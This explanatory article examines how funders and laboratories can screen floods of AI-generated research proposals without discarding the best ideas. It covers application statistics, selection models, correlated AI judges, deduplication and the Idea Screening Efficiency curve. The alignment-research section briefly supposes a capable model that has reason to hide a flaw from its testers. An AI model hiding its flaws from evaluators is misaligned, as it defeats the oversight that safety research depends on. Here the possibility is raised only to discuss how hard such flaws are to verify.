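# Screening large numbers of AI-generated research proposals without losing the best ideas

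## Why there are more research proposals than anyone can read

A research proposal states a question, gives some reason to think the answer matters, and describes how the proposer would look for it, usually with an estimate of time and money. It may be a long grant application with a budget, or a paragraph that one member of a laboratory sends to another. Somebody has to decide whether the idea gets money, equipment or even a careful reading, and they usually don't have time to consider every proposal carefully. Screening, or triage, is a quick first sort to choose which proposals get further attention.

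Until recently, the work of writing proposals limited how many were submitted. *Wissenschaft im Antragsmodus* (Think Ordo!, 2026), a German essay on research funding, treats an application as an investment. Researchers who must spend weeks or months on an application that may not be funded will hold back their weaker ideas. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reduce the time needed, so reviewers now receive ideas that once were not worth writing up. The work also deterred some excellent researchers, as the essay concedes, so a larger pile may contain more good ideas as well as more bad ones. The extra good ideas are useful only if the funder can pick them out.

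Good proposals have also become harder to pick out, because readers can no longer learn as much about an author from how carefully a proposal is written. Job applications show how quickly this can happen. Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, cites a study by Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) of five million cover letters on the hiring site Freelancer.com. As applicants started using AI, the correlation between tailoring a letter to the job and getting a callback fell by 51%, and employers turned to work history instead. Grant reviewers may well make a similar shift. Think Ordo! expects them to rely on reputation and institution, which favours an established group over an unknown postdoc with a more interesting idea.

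### How AI systems produce proposals

The simplest way to generate a research proposal is to ask a chatbot. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that those exploring new directions often ask the AI what to investigate.

An AI agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools. It can plan, search databases, write code and run several processes at once. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the company's agent Co-Scientist, in which a group of subagents repeatedly generates varied hypotheses, criticises them and ranks them. The microbiologist José Penadés gave it a problem about how antibiotic resistance spreads. His team had spent most of a decade solving the problem and had not yet published the answer. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five explanations in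 order of priority, and the first was the team's own. In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. Google DeepMind selected both examples, and five drugs are far too few to show whether Peltz or the agent chooses better, but the results make it difficult to dismiss AI-generated proposals as filler.

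Some systems continue past the proposal. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) cites Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which takes a machine-learning idea through code and experiments to a draft paper and a simulated review. To show the scale now possible, DeBardeleben describes how OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, all written by one unreleased model that the company had given about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation on ChatGPT Pro.

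Generating more proposals does not guarantee more variety. DeBardeleben describes an experiment in which Pal and colleagues ran an idea-generating system for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the system's new concepts stopped moving farther from its starting point, though it kept finding new connections among concepts it already had. Someone reading the output of such a system would find many proposals but fewer separate lines of thought.

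A model that can write proposals can also read them, and DeBardeleben accepts that AI should make selection less expensive, as it does other kinds of reasoning. However, some decisions depend on information that reasoning alone can't provide, such as a measurement nobody has made. A model can read ten thousand proposals overnight, but checking whether its ranking is reliable takes expert hours or experiments, which were already scarce. DeBardeleben therefore separates selection into two stages. The first allocates computing effort among ideas, where a mistake does little harm. The second admits a few proposals to laboratories, field campaigns or human review, where time spent on a poor proposal can't be recovered.

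### The pressure in figures

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research in the European Union, offers Starting Grants of €1.5 million over five years to early-career researchers. Its 2027 call closed on 14 October 2026 with 7,710 applications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). That is 60.4% more than the 4,807 listed in the ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025). The number of grants is due to fall from 421 to 373, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). The success rate would therefore fall from about 8.8% to about 4.8%. Most of that fall comes from the extra applications, since the rate would still have dropped to 5.5% if the ERC had kept to 421 grants.

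AI is only part of the cause, and nobody has measured how large a part. The ERC also widened eligibility for the same call, so researchers can now apply up to ten years after their doctorate instead of between two and seven years after it. UKRO's *The ERC releases its 2027 Work Programme* lists this change alongside new limits on how many proposals one researcher may submit. The wider window cannot explain all of the growth, because applications had already risen by 13% and then 22% in the two previous calls. Advanced Grants, for established researchers, also drew 37% more applications in 2026 than in 2024. AI making applications easier to write could have caused these earlier rises, but so could tighter funding elsewhere.

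AI has made proposals faster to write, but it has given reviewers little of the same help, so the pace of review still depends largely on how much time people have. In March 2026 the ERC forbade its reviewers to use generative AI to summarise or assess proposals, citing confidentiality and responsibility, which Think Ordo! considers good reasons.

In laboratories, the queue consists of untested ideas. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, about a quarter said it had shrunk, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, nearly nine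 in ten spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

These are self-reports, and Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be over-represented. A longer backlog is no loss if the ideas in it are poor. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey team had not looked at the quality of the hypotheses, though Codreanu suspected that many were worth considering. About half of the respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so the backlog may be growing fastest where ideas are most conventional.

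### One funder's response

Applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, have risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants it makes has halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. If both figures cover the same schemes, an application now has less than a third of its former chance of being funded. In September 2026 UKRI announced eight measures, to begin in October, as part of a plan to at least halve grant processing times by 2031.

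UKRI plans eight changes to how it handles applications. Two are meant to reduce the number it receives. It will limit applications more actively in calls it expects to be crowded, and will put its money for government priorities into larger, longer grants. Three change who judges the proposals. Applicants to some busy calls will review one another's proposals, which is called distributed peer review. UKRI will also test a first triage in which its own staff could reject applications without external review, and will explore AI-assisted assessment. For the remaining three, it will give programme directors more freedom in choosing an assessment method, try out scoring against several weighted criteria, and add in-person checks, such as interviews, for riskier awards. UKRI promises to keep human judgement central throughout.

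The limits on applications mostly move the work of rejection into universities, which must choose what to send. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) cites an earlier review, commissioned by UKRI, which warned that universities may have less experience of such selection and may do it worse. UKRI also has no record of the ideas that universities hold back, so it could not go back to them later.

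The AI trial has a different weakness. UKRI will run AI over past applications and compare its conclusions with the decisions people made at the time. This measures how often the AI and the people prefer the same proposal, but not whether they are right, since a model that matched every past decision would also repeat every past mistake.

### Two ways for a screen to fail

A screen makes a false acceptance when it passes a proposal that would not have proved valuable, and a false rejection when it removes one that would have. In a made-up example, 1,000 proposals arrive, 20 of them would prove valuable if someone carried them out, and the screen keeps 100.

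| | Would prove valuable (20) | Would not prove valuable (980) |
|---|---|---|
| **Screen keeps (100)** | Correct acceptance: 12 | False acceptance: 88 |
| **Screen rejects (900)** | False rejection: 8 | Correct rejection: 892 |

The kept share, the fraction of all proposals that get through, is 10%. Recall, the fraction of the truly good proposals that get through, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. A funder can always calculate the kept share but can hardly ever calculate recall, because that requires knowing how many of the rejected proposals, in the bottom row of the table, were good.

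A proposal shows its worth only when somebody carries it out. Suppose a funder screens 1,000 proposals, funds 100, and after some years counts 12 successes. The 900 rejects mostly leave no result to compare, so the funder can't tell from the successes alone how many good proposals the screen missed. The screen's recall would be 60% if the original pile held 20 good proposals, but only 12% if it held 100. In the second case, a random draw would have done almost as well, catching about ten.

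Sampling the rejected proposals is of limited help because so few of them are good. Someone who carried out 50 of the 900, chosen at random, would probably find none of the eight good ones. Some rejected ideas are pursued anyway, when the author finds money elsewhere or another group does the same work, but these cases don't show how many others were abandoned.

Screeners are also more likely to be blamed for accepting a bad proposal than for rejecting a good one. A bad proposal that is accepted has a budget, a final report and somebody who approved it, whereas rejecting a good one has no consequences for the screener. Screeners who learn only from the mistakes they hear about will tend to become stricter, whether or not the proposals warrant it. Keeping a record of rejected proposals at least makes it possible to reconsider them, and DeBardeleben advises automated laboratories to record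 both failed and rejected proposals.

### Alignment research, and problems without a score

How much a false rejection matters depends on the field. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and how to tell whether they do. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes and tests ideas in this field. A laboratory that runs many AARs will, like any funder, have more proposals than its staff can read. But if it rejects the one idea that would have exposed a dangerous flaw, the flaw may stay in systems that a great many people use, and other groups may have little time to come up with the same idea.

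Alignment research also contains two sorts of problem that call for different screening. A problem is outcome-gradable if an experiment can give a trustworthy score. The clearest examples are in mathematics and computing. Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve as an agent that needs a problem written as code and a way to score solutions. It generates many candidates, keeps the best and uses them to produce the next generation. DeBardeleben points to a public table of the largest known networks under 126 combinations of constraints. A computer can check any new entry exactly, so nobody has to judge it by how promising it sounds. In 2026, up to 7 October, contributors replaced records 192 times, across 80 of the 126 entries. The burst coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted systems, though DeBardeleben does not say that they caused it.

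An idea is outcome-gradable if its result can be given a trustworthy score, even if that score is hard to get. Peltz's liver drugs were outcome-gradable because the cells either improved or did not, but testing each drug took laboratory time.

When a problem is hard to verify, no test can score a solution, so people have to judge its quality. A single alignment proposal can involve both easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify problems. For example, researchers can train a model with a hidden flaw of their own choosing and count how often a new method detects it. They cannot yet measure how often the method would catch a flaw that nobody planted, in a model that is more capable than its testers and has some reason to hide it. If a screen lets through too many bad ideas on the first kind of problem, experiments will weed them out with a known amount of work. On the second kind, no later test will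 show whether the screen accepted a bad idea or rejected a good one, so a reader's opinion of the proposal may be the only evaluation the idea ever gets.

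## Deciding how many proposals to keep

Whether to keep 5% of the proposals or 50% depends first on whether the reader wants a good average or one exceptional idea. A charity that pays for a hundred local health projects needs most of them to work, because one great success would not make up for ninety-nine failures. Someone looking for a new approach to a hard problem may gladly accept that many failures to get one great success. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) argue in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* that most organisations looking for new ideas are in this second position, unlike a factory, which would rather make 100 sound units than one superb unit and 99 for scrap.

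The two kinds of mistake also do different amounts of harm. A false acceptance wastes the time and money spent on the next step, which may be twenty minutes of reading or three months in a laboratory. A false rejection loses the value of the idea, or less if somebody else soon has the same one. If the aim is to find the best idea and the next step is quick and inexpensive, it makes sense to keep a lot of proposals. If the next step is slow or expensive, the number to keep depends heavily on how well the screen can tell good proposals from bad ones.

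### What determines the quality of the chosen idea

Girotra and colleagues name four factors: the number of ideas, their average quality, how widely their quality varies, and how well the people choosing can recognise a good one. The first three determine how good the best idea is. Variation helps because bad ideas can be discarded, so a source that produces many bad ideas and an occasional excellent one can beat a source of steady quality. The theory treats ideas as independent draws, but variations on one AI-generated theme are not independent.

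In a test of the theory, 44 students from a product design course invented products that a sports shop or a home-furnishings shop could sell to students. Each student worked once in a group of four for 30 minutes, and once alone for ten minutes and then in a group for twenty. Each group finished by agreeing on its five best ideas. A panel of 41 business students then rated the commercial value of all 443 ideas, and 88 college students rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

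Groups whose members started alone came up with about 28 ideas, against 12 for groups that worked together throughout. The panel gave their top five ideas an average of 6.0 out of 10 for commercial value, against 5.2 for the other groups' top five. But both kinds of group were poor at finding their own best ideas. The five they chose scored 4.6 if they had started alone and 4.8 if they had not, a difference small enough to be chance. Both figures are close to the average score for all ideas in the experiment, so the groups might have done about as well by choosing five at random.

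The groups' rankings correlated with the panel's at less than 0.2. The groups were judging their own ideas, which probably made their judgments less accurate, and the panel's opinion is only a stand-in for actual sales. Still, generating better ideas did little for groups that could not tell which of their ideas were good.

### The chance that a very good idea survives

A simple model shows how the share of proposals kept and the accuracy of the screen interact. Psychologists have long used the same approach to study hiring and university admissions. *The Use of Cutting Scores in Selection Procedures* (Owen and Li, 1979) traces it to tables that Taylor and Russell published in 1939, which assume that test scores and later success both follow a bell curve.

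Let z be the true quality of a proposal, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If quality follows a normal curve, only 1% of proposals lie above z = 2.33. The screen can't see z. It gives each proposal a score, s, which is part quality and part noise:

s = r·z + √(1 − r²)·e

Here e is random error, also with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and r is the screening accuracy, the correlation between score and quality. The score depends only on quality when r = 1 and only on random error when r = 0.

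The screen keeps a share k of the proposals, those that score above a cutoff c. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a normal curve that lies below x, the cutoff is c = Φ⁻¹(1 − k). Keeping 10% puts it at 1.28. A proposal of quality z gets through if its error is large enough to lift it over the cutoff, and the chance of that is:

Φ((r·z − c) / √(1 − r²))

A proposal at the top-1% line has about a 27% chance of surviving a screen with r = 0.3 that keeps 10% of proposals. Its quality contributes 0.3 × 2.33, or 0.70, to its score. The cutoff is 1.28, so noise must add at least 0.58, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.95 does so about 27% of the time. The table gives the same proposal's chance of survival under other conditions.

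| Kept share | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 9% | 16% |
| 10% | 27% | 45% | 69% |
| 25% | 51% | 71% | 91% |
| 50% | 77% | 91% | 99% |
| 75% | 92% | 98% | over 99% |

A screen with r = 0.3 that keeps one proposal in ten will lose a proposal at the top-1% line nearly three times out of four, while a random draw would lose it 90% of the time. The same screen is much less likely to lose that proposal if it removes only the bottom half of the pile, so a weak screen is better used to trim the pile than to pick winners. For a 90% chance of keeping the proposal, a screener must keep about 70% of the pile at r = 0.3, 48% at r = 0.5 and 24% at r = 0.7. Innovation researchers plot this kind of trade-off from real ratings as an Idea Screening Efficiency curve.

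When the number of places is fixed, a strong proposal is more likely to be rejected as submissions increase. If the accuracy of the European Research Council's reviewers stayed at 0.5, the fall in its success rate from 8.8% to 4.8% would cut the chance of funding for an application just inside the top 1% from 41% to 28%.

A funder who looks only at the selected proposals may not notice such losses. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for selection models, gives an example in which half of all applicants would succeed and an employer hires the top 20% on a test with r = 0.35. About 70% of those hired succeed, which looks good next to the 50% of all applicants who would. But the employer has hired only 28% of the applicants who would have succeeded. With a perfect test, it could have hired 40% of them for the same number of jobs.

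### Turning costs into a kept share

The model can also help in deciding where to stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that only proposals above the top-1% line have any value, that each of these is worth 200 hours of work, and that a careful second reading takes one hour and always identifies them. A second reading is worthwhile whenever the chance that a proposal is above the line is greater than 1 in 200, or 0.5%.

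At r = 0.3, a proposal in the middle of the ranking still has a 0.7% chance of being that good, so the reader should read the top 67%. At r = 0.7, that chance is only about 0.06%, and the reader can stop after the top 24%.

Suppose the next step is a 20-hour experiment instead. A proposal then needs a better than 10% chance of success to qualify. At r = 0.7 about 2% of proposals do, but at r = 0.3 fewer than one in 8,000 does. A laboratory with such a weak screen should add a step before the experiment, such as a careful reading, that takes less time than the experiment and is more accurate than the first screen.

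### More proposals or better judgement

In the model, generating more proposals is a weak remedy for poor judgement. On average, the best of 100 proposals is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. But a laboratory that carries out the top-scoring proposal can expect only r times these figures, because the rest of the score is luck. At r = 0.3, the expected quality is 0.75 with 100 proposals and 0.97 with 1,000. With 100 proposals, a small improvement in judgement to r = 0.4 gives 1.00, so it helps slightly more than generating ten times as many proposals.

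*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) applied this kind of model to drug discovery and found a similar pattern. Over much of the range examined, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a laboratory test and the eventual result in patients affected the success rate of selected drugs more than a tenfold change in the number of compounds tested. When the correlation was very low, even testing thousands of times more compounds barely helped.

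In "When Quality Beats Quantity", Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley tried to explain why the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending roughly halved every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists had become far faster at making and testing compounds. They hypothesized that researchers had used up the diseases for which good laboratory tests existed, and that the remaining tests were worse predictors. Their model shows that this could account for the decline, but not that it did. It suggests caution about generating ten times as many research proposals if the extra work makes reviewers even slightly less accurate.

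### Averaging several judges

One way to raise r is to average the scores of several judges. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give a formula that Hogarth derived in 1978. If each of J judges has accuracy r, and the scores of any two of them correlate at ρ, the accuracy of the average is:

r·√J / √(1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

Judges whose errors are independent still agree a little, because their scores all partly track quality. If each judge has an accuracy of r = 0.3, the correlation between any two judges is ρ = r² = 0.09. Averaging four such judges gives an accuracy of about 0.53, and averaging ten gives about 0.7. If the screen keeps 10% of proposals, using ten judges instead of one raises the chance of keeping a proposal just good enough to be in the top 1% from 27% to 69%.

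Shared errors remove most of this benefit. If the judges' errors correlate at 0.5, ρ rises to about 0.55, and the average of ten judges has an accuracy of only 0.39. Adding more judges helps very little, because the accuracy of the average can never exceed r/√ρ, which is about 0.41 here. Even an unlimited number of these judges would keep the same proposal only 36% of the time.

Experts often give similar answers. In one case that Broomell and Budescu describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual sales of advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. By Hogarth's formula, the average of all thirteen forecasts would be only 26% more accurate than a typical one, and adding more similar colleagues could not raise the gain above 29%. Hogarth advised adding people who lower the average correlation,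 even if more accurate people are available.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the same loss in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Their work gives a convenient way to express it. J judges are equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ) independent ones, where ρ is now the correlation between the judges' errors. Researchers have recently applied this measure to panels of language models.

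In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding any number of models with the same correlation would raise that to only 2.6. On a second set of sentences, the majority vote of all nine was right 78% of the time, compared with 84% for the best single model.

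Running one model many times is unlikely to do better. Repeated runs average out the random variation between its answers, but a mistake in how the model judges research will affect every run. Training separate copies doesn't solve this either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges fine-tuned from the same base model with only the random seed changed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second copy to a panel counted for about a tenth of an independent judge.

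Using models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A panel of eleven strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three strong models alone, so independence, though useful, doesn't make up for much less accurate judges.

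These tests used questions with accepted answers, and shared errors on research proposals could be smaller or larger. But the tests do show that agreement can be misleading. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. Cooke (2025) found a similar problem with human panels. *Wisdom or Madness* compared experts' forecasts with what later happened, and agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

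### The winner's curse

Even if every judge is honest and unbiased, the top-ranked proposals will tend to be worse than their scores suggest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why with a small example. Three options each have a true value of zero. Someone estimates the value of each, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. Some estimates will be too high and some too low, but the highest is usually too high. On average it is 0.85, although the chosen option is worth zero.

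The chosen option is overestimated less when the options differ more in true value, because the one that looks best is then more likely to be the best. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced figures from a faulty simulation, a chooser whose three options are one standard deviation apart picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. When the options are two standard deviations apart, the chooser picks the best one 92% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.21.

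The overestimate grows with the number of proposals. If there were 100 equally worthless proposals instead of three, the highest estimate would be about 2.5 too high. When a funder's favourite projects fall short, it may suspect the applicants of exaggerating or the reviewers of favouritism, even though selection alone would have produced the same result.

The remedy is to adjust the estimates before acting on them. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with the value expected of a typical option. In the screening model, this means multiplying the score by r, so a proposal that scores 2.5 on a screen with r = 0.3 has an expected quality of 0.75. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tried a more elaborate version on real data at Meta and found that it removed more of the bias than existing methods did.

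If the same screen scored every proposal, this adjustment leaves their order unchanged. It can change the order when some proposals were screened more accurately than others. Suppose one proposal scores 2.0 from a single reader with r = 0.3, and another scores 1.2 from a panel with r = 0.7. The adjusted scores are 0.60 and 0.84, so the second proposal should rank first. The adjustment also matters when a laboratory is deciding whether even the top proposal justifies an expensive experiment.

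### Where the model may be wrong

The normal curve is an assumption, and the value of research may be far more skewed. If the screen ranks proposals equally well either way, the table doesn't change. A top-1% proposal has the same chance of surviving whether it is worth twice as much as an average one or a thousand times as much, but the more it is worth, the more is lost if it is rejected.

For instance, suppose that the logarithm of value follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2, a figure chosen only for illustration. The top 1% of proposals then hold about 37% of the total value. A screen with r = 0.3 retains about 25% of the value if it keeps a tenth of the proposals, and about 73% if it keeps half. Skewed value therefore strengthens the case for keeping more proposals, at least when the next step takes few resources.

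The errors may not follow a normal curve either. Cooke found that experts' percentage errors were "very fat tailed", meaning that huge mistakes were much more common than a normal curve would predict. With errors like these, it takes more scores to get a stable average, because one wild score can outweigh several sensible ones. Scannell and Bosley reran their drug model with other distributions and got often similar but sometimes different results, so the percentages here are better treated as rough guides than as forecasts.

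A more serious problem is that r describes accuracy across the whole pile. A screen may have a respectable r because it separates competent proposals from incoherent ones, yet be nearly useless for judging the most unusual ideas. If r is 0.5 overall but only 0.2 for unusual proposals, an unusual proposal whose true quality is at the top-1% line has about a 20% chance of scoring in the top tenth, instead of the 45% in the table.

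Readers might also mark unusual ideas down. If they lower the score of every unusual proposal by one standard deviation, at r = 0.3 an excellent unusual proposal has about a 5% chance of making the top tenth, compared with 10% in a random draw.

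## The first pass: removing duplicates and the weakest proposals

A sensible first pass removes only the proposals that take the least judgement to reject, because a weak screen does the least harm when it removes few proposals. Software can group proposals that repeat one another, keep one from each group, and then drop any that experts would almost certainly reject. Both steps are fast, even with thousands of proposals, but either can discard an excellent idea before anyone has read it.

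### Finding near-copies

To compare texts by meaning, a program first converts each one into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The language model that computes these lists has learned to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. "Blocking gene transfer between microbes" should therefore land near "stopping bacteria from sharing DNA", although the phrases have no words in common. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

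cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, treated as arrows, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the arrows' lengths. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The screener chooses a threshold, and the program treats any pair above it as duplicates. Checking every pair among 4,000 proposals takes about eight million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds.

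Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, used a language model to generate 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. They counted two ideas as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.8, a threshold they chose after reading examples. Removing duplicates left about 200 of each 4,000 ideas, or 5%. New ideas became rarer as the run went on, so a longer run would have added few. Expert reviewers still rated a selection of the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, so a model whose output is mostly duplicates can still produce ideas that look good individually.

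Duplicates inflate expectations of how good the best proposal will be. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 4,000 independent ideas should lie about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. If the 4,000 proposals contain only 200 distinct ideas, the best should lie about 2.7 above it, and better screening can't make up the difference.

### Where to set the threshold

If the similarity threshold is too high, some copies get through and waste reading time. If it is too low, the program merges different proposals and discards all but one of them without anyone judging their quality.

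Suppose a pile contains twenty proposals to treat an infection by giving two antibiotics together, and one to alternate the same two drugs weekly. The texts name the same drugs, bacteria and patients, and may share whole paragraphs of background. Yet one approach might prevent resistance where the other does not. An embedding of the whole text reflects all the shared material, so the one sentence that makes the alternating plan new may barely change the embedding. A new idea on a popular topic is therefore more likely to be removed as a duplicate than an equally new idea on a topic no other proposal covers.

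Some programs link proposal A to B and B to C, then put all three in one group without comparing A with C. With a similarity threshold of 0.8, A and C could have a similarity as low as 0.28, and longer chains can group unrelated proposals. Comparing each new member with a single proposal that represents the group limits this problem.

Before merging anything, someone should read a few dozen pairs of proposals with similarities just above and just below the proposed threshold, and ask whether a person who had seen one proposal would learn anything important from the other. If the answer is often yes for pairs above the threshold, it is too low. It also helps to link each merged proposal to the one the program kept, which may not be the best version, so that an expert who likes the general idea can look through the variants.

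The size of a group of similar proposals can be informative, depending on who wrote them. Kornish and Ulrich found that product ideas tend to be more valuable when several people independently suggest similar ones, perhaps because many people have the same need. Fifty similar proposals from one language model are much weaker evidence of value, since they may reflect only what that model tends to produce.

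### Different topics, same kind of idea

The proposals left after removing duplicates still resemble one another in less obvious ways. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, found that language models could produce exceptionally strong ideas but that the ideas were less varied as a set. The same pattern appeared across models, tasks and ways of prompting, but the gap in diversity ranged from about 0.4 to more than 5 standard deviations in the earlier work that the study reviews.

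In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) studied what kinds of research ideas language models favour. They took 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, extracted the main idea of each, and identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired each paper. They then gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those earlier studies and asked each model to propose a new idea, with a motivation and a method.

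Another model sorted all the ideas, human and AI, into seven types of motivation and seven types of method. Its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers. Connecting separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence was the motivation for 12.1% of the human ideas and for 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Methods that mainly combined or unified existing approaches appeared in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the AI ideas. To match the human mix of motivations, even the closest model would have needed a different type of motivation for more than a third of its ideas.

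The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Asking a model to find gaps across several papers encourages it to propose connecting them, whereas the human authors could have started anywhere. The human ideas had also survived peer review, and each came from a different team, while thousands of the AI ideas came from a single model. The bridging ideas were not necessarily shallow. The labelling model marked only 0.1% of the ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 as superficial combinations, and scored them about as high as the human ideas for naming a precise obstacle to overcome.

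A similarity threshold would not catch this pattern. A proposal that links two literatures in chemistry shares little vocabulary with one that does so in machine learning, and each may deserve a reading. But a screener who wants variety needs to know how many proposals there are of each type, and can have a model label them, as Chen and colleagues did. If six in ten link two literatures, proposals that report an unexplained failure or question an assumption may deserve a separate queue so that the screener doesn't overlook them.

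Applications to American funders show a related shift. Qian and colleagues analysed proposals to the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, as described in Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding*. They found that proposals that drew more heavily on AI stayed closer to research that had already won funding. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, grant writers quickly split into a group whose proposals showed little sign of AI and a group that relied on it much more.

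Qian and colleagues warn that AI could pull proposals "toward the centre of existing funding patterns", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*. The association between AI use and less original proposals has at least three possible explanations. AI may steer researchers towards safer projects, researchers with safer projects may use AI more, or AI may mainly change the wording, so that an original project reads like a standard one. In the last case, a strict duplicate filter could remove an original project because its author had asked a chatbot to polish the prose.

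### Predicting what experts will reject

Companies that run public idea contests had to screen large numbers of ideas before most research funders did. Bell, Pescher and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Help in Crowdsourcing?*, studied 4,191 ideas that 1,467 people had submitted to 21 contests that Hyve, an innovation company, ran for large firms. They counted an idea as good if it had made its contest's shortlist, and tried to predict the shortlists by computer.

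They began with three published theories of what makes an idea good. Toubia and Netzer proposed that good ideas balance familiar combinations of words with unusual ones. Berger and Packard had found that songs did better when their lyrics were unusual for the genre, which suggested that ideas that differ from competing ones might do better too. Stephen, Zubcsek and Goldenberg focused on the contestants, proposing that people whose contacts do not know one another pick up more varied inspiration and so have better ideas.

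Bell and colleagues turned these theories into measurements, added some of their own, and combined them by several statistical methods. The most useful was LASSO, a form of regression. Ordinary regression gives every measurement a weight, β, and chooses the weights that make the prediction error as small as possible. With many measurements and few ideas, some of those weights will fit accidents in the data. LASSO adds a penalty for large weights and minimises the total:

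prediction error + λ · (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₙ|)

The number λ sets how severe the penalty is. A measurement that improves the prediction too little to offset its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero, which removes it from the model. Bell and colleagues also tested every model on ideas that were not used to fit it. The three original studies tested their models on the same data they were fitted to, which makes a model look more accurate than it is.

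None of the theory-based models matched the experts at picking the best ideas, but a simple LASSO model was good at identifying ideas the experts would reject. This difference is plausible because some flaws, such as vagueness or irrelevance, show in an idea's vocabulary, while competent wording is only a small part of what makes an idea excellent.

The most useful single measurement was word atypicality, or how far an idea's vocabulary departs from the words common in the contest. In a contest about kitchen equipment, for example, an entry that never mentions food, heat, cleaning or storage would score high, and the model would tend to remove it. Experts preferred ideas with low atypicality, which tended to be richer and more relevant to the brief. This preference is the opposite of what the song research suggested.

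### The Idea Screening Efficiency curve

Bell and colleagues plot an Idea Screening Efficiency (ISE) curve to show how many good ideas a screen loses. The program ranks the ideas and removes them from the bottom up. The horizontal axis gives the share of all ideas removed, and the vertical axis gives the share of good ideas lost, which is 1 minus recall. A random screen would follow the diagonal, losing 30% of the good ideas when it had removed 30% of all ideas. A better screen has a curve further below the diagonal.

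The curve alone does not determine where to stop, so Bell and colleagues asked the director of Hyve's platform what losses clients would accept. The director said a screen could lose up to 15% of the good ideas if it removed 25% of all ideas, or up to 30% if it removed half. The researchers drew a line through these two limits and looked for the point where their curve lay furthest below it. Their best model reached that point after removing 44% of the ideas, including 14% of the good ones. The line allowed a loss of about 26% at that point.

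In a contest with 1,000 ideas, 100 of them good, that screen would remove 440 ideas, including 14 good ones. The experts would have 560 left to read, of which about 15% would be good, up from 10%. That is a reasonable trade-off for a company that wants a healthy set of new products. Someone looking for the single best idea would still face a noticeable risk of losing it, and might choose to remove far fewer ideas.

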